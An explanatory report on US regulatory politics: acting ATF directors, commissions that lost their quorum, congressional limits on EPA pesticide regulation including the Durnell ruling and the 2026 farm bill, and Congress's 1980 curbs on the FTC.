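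ATF's records show how little the time limit can change. Brandon became acting director on 1 April 2015. On 28 October, 210 days later, Brandon's title changed to "Deputy Director, Head of the Bureau", according to ATF's *Executive Staff*, which gives no reason. Brandon ran ATF for another three and a half years. When Brandon retired in 2019, Attorney General William Barr appointed Regina Lombardo "Acting Deputy Director" (Department of Justice, *Attorney General Appoints Regina Lombardo Acting Deputy Director*, 2019), and Lombardo led the bureau for the next two years.

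Courts have recently become less tolerant of such arrangements. In *United States v. Giraud* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to let the Justice Department delegate all the powers of a vacant prosecutor's post to a person who couldn't lawfully fill it as an acting official. Agencies with their own succession laws can also misapply them. Between August 2020 and January 2021, judges found in six opinions that the Department of Homeland Security had violated its own statute, or probably had, when it installed Chad Wolf as acting secretary. One of the judges set aside the limits Wolf had placed on a programme for immigrants who had come to the country as children.

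### Acting heads who acted

ATF has both tightened and loosened its policy towards gun dealers under acting directors, so its record only partly supports Giffords's claim that a lack of senior leadership leads the bureau to treat dealers as partners. Marvin Richardson was acting director when ATF adopted its zero-tolerance policy towards dealers in January 2022, the harshest in years. Another acting director was in charge when the Trump administration repealed it in April 2025. ATF also had no confirmed director when it wrote its 2018 ban on bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Matthew Whitaker, who signed the ban, was only acting attorney general. Gun owners challenged his authority, but an appeals court declined to block the ban on that ground because William Barr had since approved it as the confirmed attorney general. The Supreme Court struck down the ban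 in 2024 because it went beyond the statute.

ATF made more compliance inspections in fiscal 2011, when it had an acting director all year, than in fiscal 2024 under Dettelbach, a confirmed director, although it had over 200 more investigators by 2024. Two years are limited evidence, but they make it hard to argue that having an acting director was the main obstacle to inspections.

An acting head with firm White House backing can evidently do a great deal, and that backing matters to a confirmed head too. The new ATF director, Cekada, and the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, announced a package of looser gun rules in April 2026, on the day the Senate confirmed Cekada, according to Roll Call's *Senate confirms ATF director who announces new rules* (2026). ATF must therefore have drafted most of the package under Driscoll, its acting head. Cekada had also defended the administration's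 practice of lending ATF agents to immigration enforcement, telling senators that it fitted the bureau's mission (Government Executive's *Career agent confirmed to lead ATF despite GOP’s past push* (2026)).

ATF's zero-tolerance policy, which began under an acting head, continued after Dettelbach became director and ended only when the presidency changed hands. Gun-control supporters can still object that forceful policies from acting heads don't last, but the ATF case suggests that this depends more on elections than on the director's status.

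### When a commission can't vote

Congress excluded the members of most multi-member boards from the Vacancies Act, so a president can't fill an empty seat on those boards with an acting member. In 2025 and 2026, two trial courts ruled against attempts to do so at small foreign-aid foundations and treated the supposed members' acts as void. Staff can usually continue work the board has already delegated to them, but decisions Congress reserved for the members have to wait for a quorum.

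| Commission | Quorum | Period without one | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 2 of 3 | January 2017 to March 2022 | Terms ended and the Senate confirmed no successors |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 2 of 3 | April to October 2025 | President Trump fired one member and another retired |
| National Labor Relations Board | 3 of 5 | January 2008 to March 2010 | Terms ended during a dispute over nominees |
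| National Labor Relations Board | 3 of 5 | Most of 2025 | President Trump fired a member |
| Federal Election Commission | 4 of 6 | From May 2025 | Two members left and President Trump fired a third |

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who say that an agency wrongly dismissed or punished them. While the board lacked a quorum before March 2022, its administrative judges kept deciding cases, but the board could not review their decisions. Employees who lost could go straight to a federal court, but those who won were sometimes worse off, because the agency could ask the board for review and so delay paying their lost wages until the board had a quorum. From March 2019 the board had no members. The new members who arrived in March 2022 inherited about 3,800 cases and took until early 2025 to clear nearly all of them. Within months the board lost its quorum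 again, just as mass dismissals of federal workers were causing a surge in appeals. The Senate restored the quorum that October by confirming James Woodall.

The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between private employers and unions, tried to avoid losing its quorum. Late in 2007, when it had four members and two were about to leave, it delegated its powers to a group of three, expecting the two remaining members to act as that group's quorum. The pair decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months. New Process Steel, a company that had lost two of them, argued that two members could not exercise the board's powers. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, holding that a group using the board's full powers had to keep at least three members.

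President Obama tried another route in January 2012, appointing three members to the National Labor Relations Board while the Senate was holding only brief pro forma sessions. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held those appointments invalid as well, putting hundreds more decisions in doubt. The employers and unions in these cases had argued, paid lawyers and sometimes complied before learning that the board had lacked the power to decide.

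The labour board lost its quorum in 2025 when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, whose term had more than three years left. Courts briefly reinstated Wilcox twice before the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while the case continued. The Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* made such firings much easier. The Senate brought the board back to three members by confirming two in December 2025, but the existing member's term ran only until August 2026.

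### The election commission's nineteen months

The Federal Election Commission enforces the limits on campaign money. By law, no more than three of its six members may belong to one party, and enforcement takes four votes. The design resembles the compromises Moe described, since each party wanted to be sure the other couldn't use the regulator against it.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lost its quorum on 1 May 2025. A Republican member had resigned in January, Trump had fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub in February, and a second Republican left at the end of April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum*. Candidates still file financial reports, and staff still publish them. But the Congressional Research Service notes that without four members the commission can't hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law. The Justice Department can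 still bring criminal cases.

In April 2026 the Federal Election Commission notified a federal court that, without a quorum, it couldn't authorize anyone to contest a lawsuit against it (FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026)). The law does give the public a slow and expensive way around a commission that can't act. If a court finds that the commission has unlawfully failed to act on a complaint, and the commission still does nothing, the person who complained can sue the alleged offender directly.

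Shana Broussard, who chairs the Federal Election Commission, put its backlog at 195 enforcement matters early in 2026, up from 190 in December, according to NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing*. The advocacy group Public Citizen puts it at 307, perhaps because it counts differently. Many of these cases will become too old to pursue if they wait, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty.

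Responsibility for this gap is unusually easy to divide between Trump and the Senate. Trump helped cause it by firing Weintraub, and he named no replacements until 11 February 2026, more than nine months after the quorum was lost. The Senate then took almost ten more months. A committee approved the two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood (2026), *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate planned to vote on them on the evening of 7 December, as part of a list of more than 100 nominees (Greenwood (2026), *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Issue One, a group that favours stricter campaign-finance rules, published *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026) before the senators had voted.

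With Stow and Woodson, the commission would have exactly four members, two from each party, so a single dissent would block any enforcement action. A full commission can also deadlock. Public Citizen traces the commission's troubles to 2008, when, it says, Republican leaders began choosing commissioners who disliked the rules they were to enforce.

### Do vacancies make agencies perform worse?

The harm is easy to see when a commission lacks a quorum, because the board stops issuing decisions and the unheard cases can be counted. It is much harder to measure at an agency with an acting head.

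"Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?" (Christopher Piper and David Lewis, *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, 2023) combines records of vacancies during the first Trump administration with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated how well agencies did their work. Agencies with longer vacancies tended to get lower ratings. The study applies one measure to many agencies, which case histories can't do. But the ratings are opinions, and executives may have marked an agency down because they knew it lacked a leader. A president may also neglect to fill posts at agencies that are already struggling or out of favour, in which case the poor performance would have come before the vacancies. The results may not hold for other administrations either, since this one had an unusual preference for acting officials.

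The Center for Presidential Transition's *Updating the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* suggests that performance might suffer because acting officials often lack the standing that confirmation brings, and many have to do two jobs at once. Jones, for example, ran ATF for nearly two years while still the chief federal prosecutor in Minnesota. Staff who expect a new boss within months also have less reason to begin anything difficult.

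An agency may lose political weight during a vacancy but gain experience, because career staff often fill in. Lewis's earlier study, "Testing Pendleton's Premise" (*Journal of Politics*, 2007), found that federal programmes run by political appointees got lower grades from President George W. Bush's budget office than those run by career managers. O'Connell's "Actings" (*Columbia Law Review*, 2020) defends acting officials on similar grounds, arguing that many are capable deputies who keep an agency working while the president and Senate disagree. O'Connell would rather tighten the rules than end the practice.

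Christina Kinane argued in "Control without Confirmation" (*American Political Science Review*, 2021) that vacancies are often a president's choice, whereas both approaches treat them as accidents or failures. Kinane collected data on Senate-confirmed posts in the fifteen cabinet departments from 1977 to 2016, and separated those left empty from those with an acting official. The pattern was consistent with presidents choosing between an empty post, an acting official and a nomination according to whether they want an office to do more or less. An empty post can slow work that the president dislikes, while an acting official can carry out the president's policy without first having to satisfy senators. Kinane had to infer motives from patterns, since presidents seldom explain why they didn't make a nomination. Trump came close to explaining in January 2019, when he said of acting cabinet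 members, "It gives me more flexibility."

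## How did Congress limit pesticide regulation?

Congress put most of its limits on gun regulation into spending bills, but it more often limited pesticide regulation by rewriting the authorizing statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). It added steps and costs to banning a pesticide and postponed the reviews that might lead to a ban. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to work within these limits since 1970.

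### From the Agriculture Department to EPA

The 1947 version of FIFRA required companies to register their pesticides with the secretary of agriculture but did not let the secretary refuse a registration, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Congress gave the secretary that power in 1964. But the Agriculture Department's main job was to help farmers grow more, and pesticides helped them do so. In December 1970, President Nixon moved pesticide regulation to the new EPA.

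Two years later Congress gave EPA a much stronger law. A company must submit its test data and a proposed label, and EPA may register the product only if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment. EPA weighs the risks against economic and social benefits, so it can approve a hazardous chemical that farmers badly need. The company must use the label EPA approves. EPA can cancel a registration, and it can suspend sales at once if waiting would create an imminent hazard.

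Farm interests kept much of their influence in Congress after pesticide regulation moved from the Agriculture Department to EPA. The agriculture committees still write FIFRA. For EPA's first few years, its budget also went through a House subcommittee chaired by Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi Democrat who had written a book defending pesticides.

### Consulting the Agriculture Department first

EPA banned nearly all uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972, after a seven-month hearing with 125 witnesses. In 1974 it suspended aldrin and dieldrin, which corn growers used against soil insects, and moved against two more farm insecticides. Farm-state members of the House wanted to give the secretary of agriculture a veto over such decisions. In November 1975 Congress compromised and required EPA only to consult the secretary.

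| EPA's action | Agriculture Department | Agriculture committees | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a pesticide | Sees the notice, with an analysis of the effect on farming, 60 days before the company or the public | No required copy | Comments on health and environment |
| Propose a rule | Sees it 60 days before EPA signs | Receive a copy at the same time | Comments |
| Issue the final rule | Sees it 30 days before EPA signs | Receive a copy at the same time | Comments |

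The minimum delay is therefore two months for a cancellation and three for a rule. Congress later added another 60 days between when EPA sends a final rule to the House and Senate and when the rule takes effect. The two chambers could also veto a pesticide rule without the president's approval from 1980 until 1983, when the Supreme Court ended such vetoes.

These waits are short compared with a contested cancellation, during which the product normally stays on sale, and they matter less than the leverage the process gives the secretary of agriculture and manufacturers. If the secretary objects within 30 days, EPA must publish the objection with its reply, and a manufacturer can use the secretary's crop-loss figures at the hearing. The 1975 law also requires EPA to consider how a cancellation would affect farm production and food prices, and to explain why it did not choose a lighter restriction.

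Moe's account of how losing groups ask for "objective" assessments fits this history well. Still, EPA's toxicologists knew less than the Agriculture Department about what happens to crops when farmers lose a pesticide, and the department can only comment. The scientific panel can help EPA, because its support makes a ban easier to defend in court. EPA may skip the consultation when it has to suspend a pesticide to prevent an imminent hazard to human health.

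### A bill for each emergency ban

Under the 1972 law, if EPA suspended a pesticide as an imminent hazard and then cancelled it, EPA had to compensate everyone who still owned some and accept the unwanted stock for disposal. A company lost its claim only if it had known of the problem and kept producing the pesticide without telling EPA. EPA owed no compensation for an ordinary cancellation, with no suspension first, so it had to pay only when it banned chemicals it thought too dangerous to leave on sale.

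Dinoseb, a weedkiller used on crops such as soybeans, potatoes and peas, shows how the payments worked. EPA suspended it in October 1986 after studies indicated that it could cause birth defects in the children of women exposed during pregnancy. Each owner's payment was based on what their stock had cost, up to its market value. This table uses invented quantities and prices, but the actual rules from before and after Congress changed them in 1988.

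| Owner | Stock and cost | Loss | Who paid under the 1972 law | Who pays under the 1988 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 1,000,000 lb at $2 | $2.0 million | EPA | Nobody, unless Congress votes money for that payment |
| Dealers | 500,000 lb at $3 | $1.5 million | EPA | The company that sold it to them, unless it had ruled out refunds in writing |
| Farmers | 200,000 lb at $4 | $0.8 million | EPA | The Judgment Fund, which pays court awards against the government |

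In this example EPA would have owed $4.3 million under the old law, not counting the cost of destroying the chemical. It would have had to find the money in its own budget or ask Congress for more. Under the 1988 law, taxpayers would owe $800,000, and none of it would come from EPA's budget.

Under the old law, EPA paid only for unused stock, so it could also reduce the bill by giving owners time to use up what they had. In the example, letting farmers spray for one more season would have saved $800,000 but exposed more of the people the suspension was meant to protect.

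Compensating owners of banned pesticides was reasonable because they had bought a product the government had approved, and a farmer who expects compensation is less likely to spray a banned chemical or dump it in a ditch. In 1988, Congress kept compensation for farmers but ended it for manufacturers, who know most about their products' risks. It is hard to say how often the cost of compensation had deterred EPA from acting. EPA rarely used emergency suspensions, but it also needed strong evidence for them, and growers fought them in court. After EPA suspended dinoseb, farmers in the Pacific Northwest persuaded a federal judge to let some of them keep using it for a time.

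### Old chemicals on thin data

Companies had registered most pesticides before anyone required modern tests for cancer, birth defects or harm to wildlife. The 1972 law told EPA to review all of them against the new standard by October 1976. Congress extended the deadline by a year in 1975 and removed it in 1978.

Older pesticides stayed on sale while EPA reviewed them, so a slow review had much the same effect as an approval. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, estimated that only about one in ten pesticide ingredients had enough data for a complete health assessment. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its 1986 report *EPA's Formidable Task to Assess and Regulate Their Risks* that EPA had made preliminary assessments of about a fifth of some 600 older active ingredients and had finished a final reassessment of none. GAO expected the work to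 run into the twenty-first century. In 1992 it told Congress that EPA had re-registered two of about 19,000 older products after some twenty years of collecting data on them.

Congress required these reviews without funding them, then removed the deadline that someone could hold EPA to. It never forbade the reviews, and EPA caused part of the delay itself. Missing data also take years to produce, because a cancer study on rats lasts about two years before anyone analyses it.

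The 1988 amendments improved the process considerably. They set a five-phase timetable, required companies to supply missing studies, and charged them up to $150,000 for each active ingredient, plus yearly fees. EPA made its last decisions in 2008, about a decade later than planned. Of 613 groups of related ingredients, 229 ended in cancellation, often because a company chose not to pay for new tests. The cancellations show that many products had stayed on the market partly because nobody had made companies defend them, but they don't measure danger, since a company may abandon a safe chemical that earns little.

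### Who pays for the reviews

EPA also sets tolerances, the maximum amounts of a pesticide that may remain on food. A 1996 law required EPA to charge fees to cover the cost of this work, and EPA proposed raising them in June 1999. Pesticide makers objected to paying for reassessing old limits. Growers of minor crops feared that companies would drop uses that earned too little to justify the fee.

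Congress responded with a rider that barred EPA from issuing the fee rule, and renewed the rider through fiscal 2003. One version allowed EPA to keep developing the rule. By the test of duty and means, this was a mild weakening, because the statute still required EPA to charge full cost but EPA could not do so. EPA still had to set tolerances, and had to pay for more of that work from appropriations it also needed for its other programs.

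Pesticide companies and environmental groups negotiated the replacement. The Pesticide Registration Improvement Act, which Congress attached to a spending act in January 2004, suspended tolerance fees and set a fee and a deadline for each kind of application. A company with a new active ingredient for food crops paid about $475,000 at first, and EPA had to decide within roughly two years. Congress has renewed the system four times, most recently in December 2022.

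The rider left EPA more dependent on the appropriations committees. The negotiated fees give it money that a hostile subcommittee cannot easily take away, but the money comes from the companies it regulates, and they have a say in the fees each time the law comes up for renewal. The fee pays for a decision by a set date, and EPA may refuse the application, so the arrangement is less corrupting than it first looks. But it biases EPA toward handling applications for new products first, because those have deadlines and there is no deadline for taking a second look at an old product, even when people might benefit from one.

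To keep fees from replacing public money, Congress barred EPA from charging them if the pesticide programme's appropriation fell below a set floor. But it waived the floor in several years' spending acts.

### When Congress tightened the rules

Congress also tightened some pesticide rules. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed the House with no votes against it, replaced cost-benefit analysis for residues on food with a stricter test, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". EPA must add up a person's exposure from food, water and home use, and normally apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for children. The law gave EPA ten years to reassess more than 9,700 existing tolerances, and EPA finished nearly all of them on time. The law also began the current cycle, in which EPA must review every pesticide every 15 years.

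The industry gained in return, because the 1996 act exempted pesticide residues from an older clause that banned any trace of a cancer-causing additive in processed food. Courts had begun to apply that clause strictly to pesticides. Both sides could vote for the bill because each disliked part of the existing law.

Congress also used a rider to make EPA stricter. Companies had begun to submit studies in which paid volunteers swallowed small doses of pesticide, partly because human data could justify a smaller safety margin than animal data. In August 2005 Congress barred EPA from spending money to use such studies, or to run its own, until it had issued an ethics rule. Congress gave EPA 180 days to issue the rule, ruled out tests on pregnant women and children, and required an independent review board. EPA issued the rule in early 2006, and the spending ban ended. The gun riders set no similar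 condition that ATF could meet to end them.

### The fight over warning labels

Since 1972 FIFRA has barred states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, so they cannot require stricter labels. This is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. States may still restrict the sale or use of a pesticide. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that towns may do so too, but more than 40 states have since taken that power away from their towns.

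Courts took much longer to settle whether a lawsuit over a missing warning counts as a state labelling requirement. In 2005 the Supreme Court let 29 Texas peanut farmers continue suing Dow over a weedkiller that had damaged their crops. Coppess (2026) points out in *Chemical Collision* that FIFRA gives injured farmers no federal remedy, and that the Court thought the threat of damages would encourage manufacturers to comply with the law.

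The stakes rose with lawsuits over Roundup, a weedkiller made by Monsanto, which the German company Bayer now owns. EPA has concluded since 1991 that its active ingredient, glyphosate, is unlikely to cause cancer in people, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. After the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015, tens of thousands of Roundup users with cancer sued.

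Bayer and farm groups asked Congress for help. The House's draft spending bill for fiscal 2026 would have barred EPA from approving any label that differed from its own health assessment or cancer classification. Supporters said this only held EPA to its own science. Critics replied that EPA completes a full assessment about once every 15 years, so it could not have approved a stronger warning based on new evidence until it had redone the assessment. Negotiators dropped the provision before the act became law in January 2026.

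Section 10205 of the House farm bill would have stopped states and courts from requiring a label different from EPA's, even "indirectly", or from holding a company liable for not using one. Coppess reads the wording as protecting companies from nearly all liability, since an award of damages is itself a requirement to pay. Section 10206 would have stopped towns and cities from regulating pesticides at all, even near schools. The House Agriculture Committee (2026) said the changes would protect uniform labels, and argued that states would keep their power over sale and use and that EPA would still have to withdraw unsafe products.

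Uniform pesticide labels are valuable to farmers. A label gives the legal instructions for using the product, and a company facing fifty versions might stop selling in some states. Supporters warned of turmoil in the food supply, according to Agri-Pulse's *House votes to remove pesticide shield language from farm bill*. Farmers were also among the opponents, because they handle these chemicals most and sometimes sue over them.

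On 30 April the House voted 280 to 142 to strike both provisions and a third on the lawful use of pesticides. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican allied with the Make America Healthy Again movement, proposed the amendment. She said in *House Passes Rep. Luna's Amendment to Remove Pesticide Liability Protections* (2026) that it restored Americans' right to sue the companies. Picon and Yachnin (2026) reported in *Senate farm bill leaves out contentious policies. Democrats are not impressed* that the Senate committee's June draft avoided the subject.

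### Monsanto v. Durnell

Eight weeks after the House vote, the Supreme Court gave the industry much of what Congress had refused. John Durnell of St. Louis had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the Court reversed, 7 to 2.

Both sides agreed that a duty enforced through a lawsuit can be a state labelling requirement. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that EPA's approval of a label is a federal requirement, because a company that changes its label without permission faces penalties. A verdict imposing a cancer warning that EPA did not require therefore adds to federal law, which FIFRA forbids. He said the peanut farmers' case was different because the farmers had complained about how well the product worked, which EPA does not check when it registers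 a pesticide.

Monsanto also had a strong fairness argument, since Missouri had punished it for using the label that federal law required. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a dissent, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, that the majority had put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection, according to News From The States.

The ruling is narrower than section 10205. It covers health warnings that EPA had judged unnecessary after assessing the data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026). Claims that a product was badly made or unsafely designed can still go ahead if they don't require a different label. Congress could reverse the ruling by amending FIFRA. In August, Republicans on the Senate Agriculture Committee voted down an amendment that would have protected the right to sue (SEJ, *Senate Republicans Vote Down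 Farm Bill Amendment On Pesticide Liability*, 2026).

*Durnell* did not weaken EPA and, if anything, gave its decisions more weight, but it removed a check that had worked when EPA was slow. Durnell's lawyers had asked what happens when evidence of harm appears after EPA has approved a label. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that companies must report new evidence, anyone may petition EPA, and EPA must review each registration every 15 years.

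### Reviews postponed again

The first round of those 15-year reviews was due by October 2022. That December, Congress passed a spending act that extended the deadline to October 2026. Section 10204 of the House farm bill would extend it again, to 2031, for hundreds of overdue reviews, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026). Luna's amendment did not change that section.

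The House passed the farm bill by 224 votes to 200. The Senate committee rejected its version by one vote in August, then approved it by one vote in September (Congressional Research Service, *The 2026 Farm Bill*, 2026). On 6 December the leaders of both committees released a compromise. *Despite Key Victories, Farm Bill Deal Perpetuates a Broken Food System* (Fox, 2026), a statement by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, lists the pesticide provisions that survived. They include the five-year delay, more influence for the Agriculture Department over EPA's decisions, and new economic analysis before EPA can require measures to reduce a pesticide's risks. The last two extend what Congress began in 1975. According to Beyond Pesticides, which campaigns against pesticide use, the House version would have the Agriculture Department consider the economic costs of such measures when EPA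 put them out for comment.

EPA has a good excuse for some of the delay, because it must also check each chemical's effects on endangered species, which it had neglected to do for decades. A deadline it can't meet mostly produces lawsuits. But those lawsuits are one of the few ways an outsider can make EPA finish a review, and an extension removes that option until 2031. By the test of duty and means, openly postponing a duty is closer to control than to weakening. A second postponement in four years, with no money tied to finishing the work, is harder to defend as control.

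The bill would delay reviews of pesticides including glyphosate, according to Fox. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out EPA's most recent finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, because the evidence EPA cited did not support it. If a new review finds a risk, EPA can require the warning that Missouri's courts can no longer require. Congress had until 11 December to pass the compromise as part of a year-end funding package (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*).

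## What happened when consumer regulators took on many industries at once?

EPA's pesticide office faces chemical companies and farm groups, and ATF faces gun owners and dealers. The two main American consumer regulators deal with far more industries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices in nearly every trade, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees about 15,000 kinds of household product. Congress cut back both within fifteen months, in 1980 and 1981.

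### Rules for whole industries

For most of the twentieth century the FTC pursued companies one at a time, and a first offender usually got an order to stop. A rule can bind a whole industry at once, but companies disputed whether the FTC had the power to write one. *Hybrid Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission*, a study for ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes the argument in Congress. Opponents wanted restrictions on any such power, while the FTC and its supporters thought the ordinary rulemaking procedure was enough. In January 1975 the Magnuson-Moss Act confirmed the power but required hearings at which critics of a rule could cross-examine witnesses.

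The FTC soon proposed rules for funeral directors, used-car dealers, vocational schools, hearing-aid sellers and mobile-home makers, among others. Michael Pertschuk became its chairman in spring 1977, after fourteen years on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the FTC. Pertschuk (1981) conceded in *Stoning the National Nanny* that critics had been fair to call many of the early proposals too broad.

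In 1978 the FTC began a proceeding on television advertising to children, after petitions from parents, teachers and dentists. Westen, who ran the proceeding, describes two proposed bans in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. One covered all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. The other covered advertising to children of about eight to eleven for sugary products that harm teeth. The FTC called such advertising both deceptive and unfair. The unfairness charge was more useful because an advertisement can be unfair without containing a false claim.

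Pertschuk had expected the subject of children's advertising to protect the FTC, since few politicians would want to side with cereal makers against children. But a *Washington Post* editorial said the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny", which let opponents present it as an intrusion on parents. The affected industries reportedly raised $16 million to fight it. Thirty-two companies and associations worked together through Tom Boggs, a well-connected Democratic lobbyist. The hearings produced 60,000 pages of expert testimony, according to CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids* (2017).

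### The "Victims of the FTC"

The FTC's authorization, the law that permits Congress to fund the agency, had expired in 1977. The agency needed a new one, and Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls that bill the FTC's "Achilles' heel" because any company with a grievance could seek to amend it.

Many industries had complaints about the FTC. Life insurers wanted it to stop studying them. Sunkist, the citrus growers' cooperative, wanted to end a monopoly case, and the makers of Formica wanted to keep a trademark that the FTC considered a generic word. Encyclopaedia Britannica objected to an order requiring its door-to-door sellers to show a card identifying themselves as sellers. A Chamber of Commerce spokesman said they all belonged to a society of "Victims of the FTC".

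Senator Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, planned to put every exemption that either chamber had passed into the final bill. He reasoned that the groups behind the exemptions could together deter a presidential veto or win enough votes to override one. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version 15 to 0. "If this doesn't stop them, I don't know what will," said Senator John Danforth, a Missouri Republican, according to Time's *Open Season on the FTC*.

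Most of the detail about lobbying comes from Pertschuk, who took part in the fight. He recalls that Boggs raised money for the Senate Democrats' campaign committee, which Ford chaired. He also acknowledges that unions and groups representing older people lobbied for the FTC, and that its staff helped plan their strategy as a "silent partner", although the law bars agencies from spending public money to lobby Congress.

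### A day without the FTC

The House passed its bill by 321 to 63 in November 1979, according to Voteview's roll-call archive (*96th Congress > House > Vote 606*, 1979). Only six of 108 Southern members voted no (Suitts, *Federal Trade Commission*, 1980). These were the main votes in 1980.

| Date in 1980 | Question | Result | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Senate: let Congress review FTC rules | Failed, 44–53 | Voteview, Senate 543 |
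| 28 February | House: insist on such a review | Passed, 257–115 | Voteview, House 768 |
| 26 March | House: stopgap money, with no new rules | Passed, 216–201 | Voteview, House 815 |
| 1 May | House: money to reopen the FTC | Passed, 284–96 | Voteview, House 863 |
| 1 May | Senate: the same | Passed, 71–10 | Voteview |
| 21 May | Senate: the final act | Passed, 74–15 | Voteview, Senate 660 |

Democrats controlled both chambers, so many of the votes against a Democratic administration's FTC came from its own party.

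The March funding ran out on 30 April. Agencies had always worked through such gaps because they assumed Congress would pay later, but the attorney general had just advised that the Antideficiency Act required them to stop. On 1 May the FTC became the first agency to close for lack of an appropriation, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025). Eleven investigators who were searching oil companies' documents in Texas had to go home, according to Bangor Daily News' *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019). That day Congress passed a resolution by Representative Jamie Whitten, the defender of pesticides, to fund the FTC with money from the State Department's budget.

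President Carter had promised to veto any bill that would cripple the FTC. At a White House meeting in April, he told the negotiators which exemptions he would refuse. They gave up trying to stop the funeral rule and the Sunkist case, but kept a provision letting Congress veto FTC rules. Carter (1980), in *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313*, called that provision unwise and unconstitutional, but he signed the bill because "the very existence of this agency is at stake".

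### What the 1980 act took away

The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 restricted the FTC but also gave it some benefits, including three years of authorized funding and a new way to demand evidence from companies.

| Subject | Restriction | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising to children | No rule on grounds of unfairness, in that proceeding or a similar one | Permanent |
| Other advertising | No money to start a rule on grounds of unfairness | Fiscal 1980–82 |
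| Insurance | Studies only if most members of the House or Senate commerce committee ask | Permanent |
| Product standards | No rules under the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices | Permanent |
| Funerals | Money only for a rule on price disclosure and a few specified abuses | Fiscal 1980–82 |
| Farm cooperatives | No money to investigate conduct that antitrust law already exempts | Fiscal 1980–82 |
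| Trademarks | No money to seek cancellation of a name for having become generic | Fiscal 1980–82 |
| All new rules | Both chambers together could veto a rule within 90 days | Until September 1982 |

The permanent restrictions openly changed the FTC's authority, so by the test of duty and means they are closer to control than to weakening. The limit on insurance also makes problems in that market harder to prove, because an agency that can't study a market will struggle to show that anything is wrong with it. In 1979 FTC staff estimated that savings in whole-life policies earned an average of 1.3 percent a year. Insurers could fairly answer that the states already regulated them, but no state had the FTC's view of the national market.

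The FTC could still have regulated children's advertising as deceptive. It dropped the proceeding in 1981 after its staff found evidence of deception but no workable remedy. Pertschuk, by then a commissioner but no longer chairman, thought the agency was following Congress's implied wishes as well as its explicit ones.

Congress used its veto over FTC rules once, in May 1982, against a rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose defects they knew about. The Senate voted 69 to 27 and the House 286 to 133. The Supreme Court ended such vetoes the following year, but the FTC then issued a weaker rule without the disclosure requirement. The House also voted to stop the FTC from regulating doctors and other professionals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote seeks damper on FTC regulatory powers*, but that exemption never became law.

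### The price of a slower procedure

Most agencies publish a proposed rule, take written comments and explain their final decision. *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2015) lists the extra steps the FTC must take, mostly because of the 1975 and 1980 acts. It must announce its plans before it proposes a rule and notify two congressional committees. It must analyse the costs and benefits of each alternative. If anyone asks, it must hold a hearing under an independent officer, who then recommends a decision. Courts also examine the evidence for the rule more strictly than usual.

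Rules took almost six years on average under these procedures, compared with less than one year for rules the FTC issued in the ordinary way, according to Lubbers's figures in Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process*. The gap overstates the effect of procedure, because Congress had ordered the quick rules and often settled much of their content. On Lubbers's list, the FTC finished its eyeglasses rule in 2.4 years and its home insulation rule in 1.8 years under the 1975 act. Its older rules that survive today had taken 2.9 years on average, so the 1975 hearings alone did not make rules slow.

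Walters (2022) argues in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss* that FTC rulemaking ended for political reasons, namely a stronger business lobby, a hostile Congress and leaders who disliked regulation. In 2024 the FTC finished rules against fake reviews and against impersonating businesses or government offices, each in about two years, which partly supports this argument.

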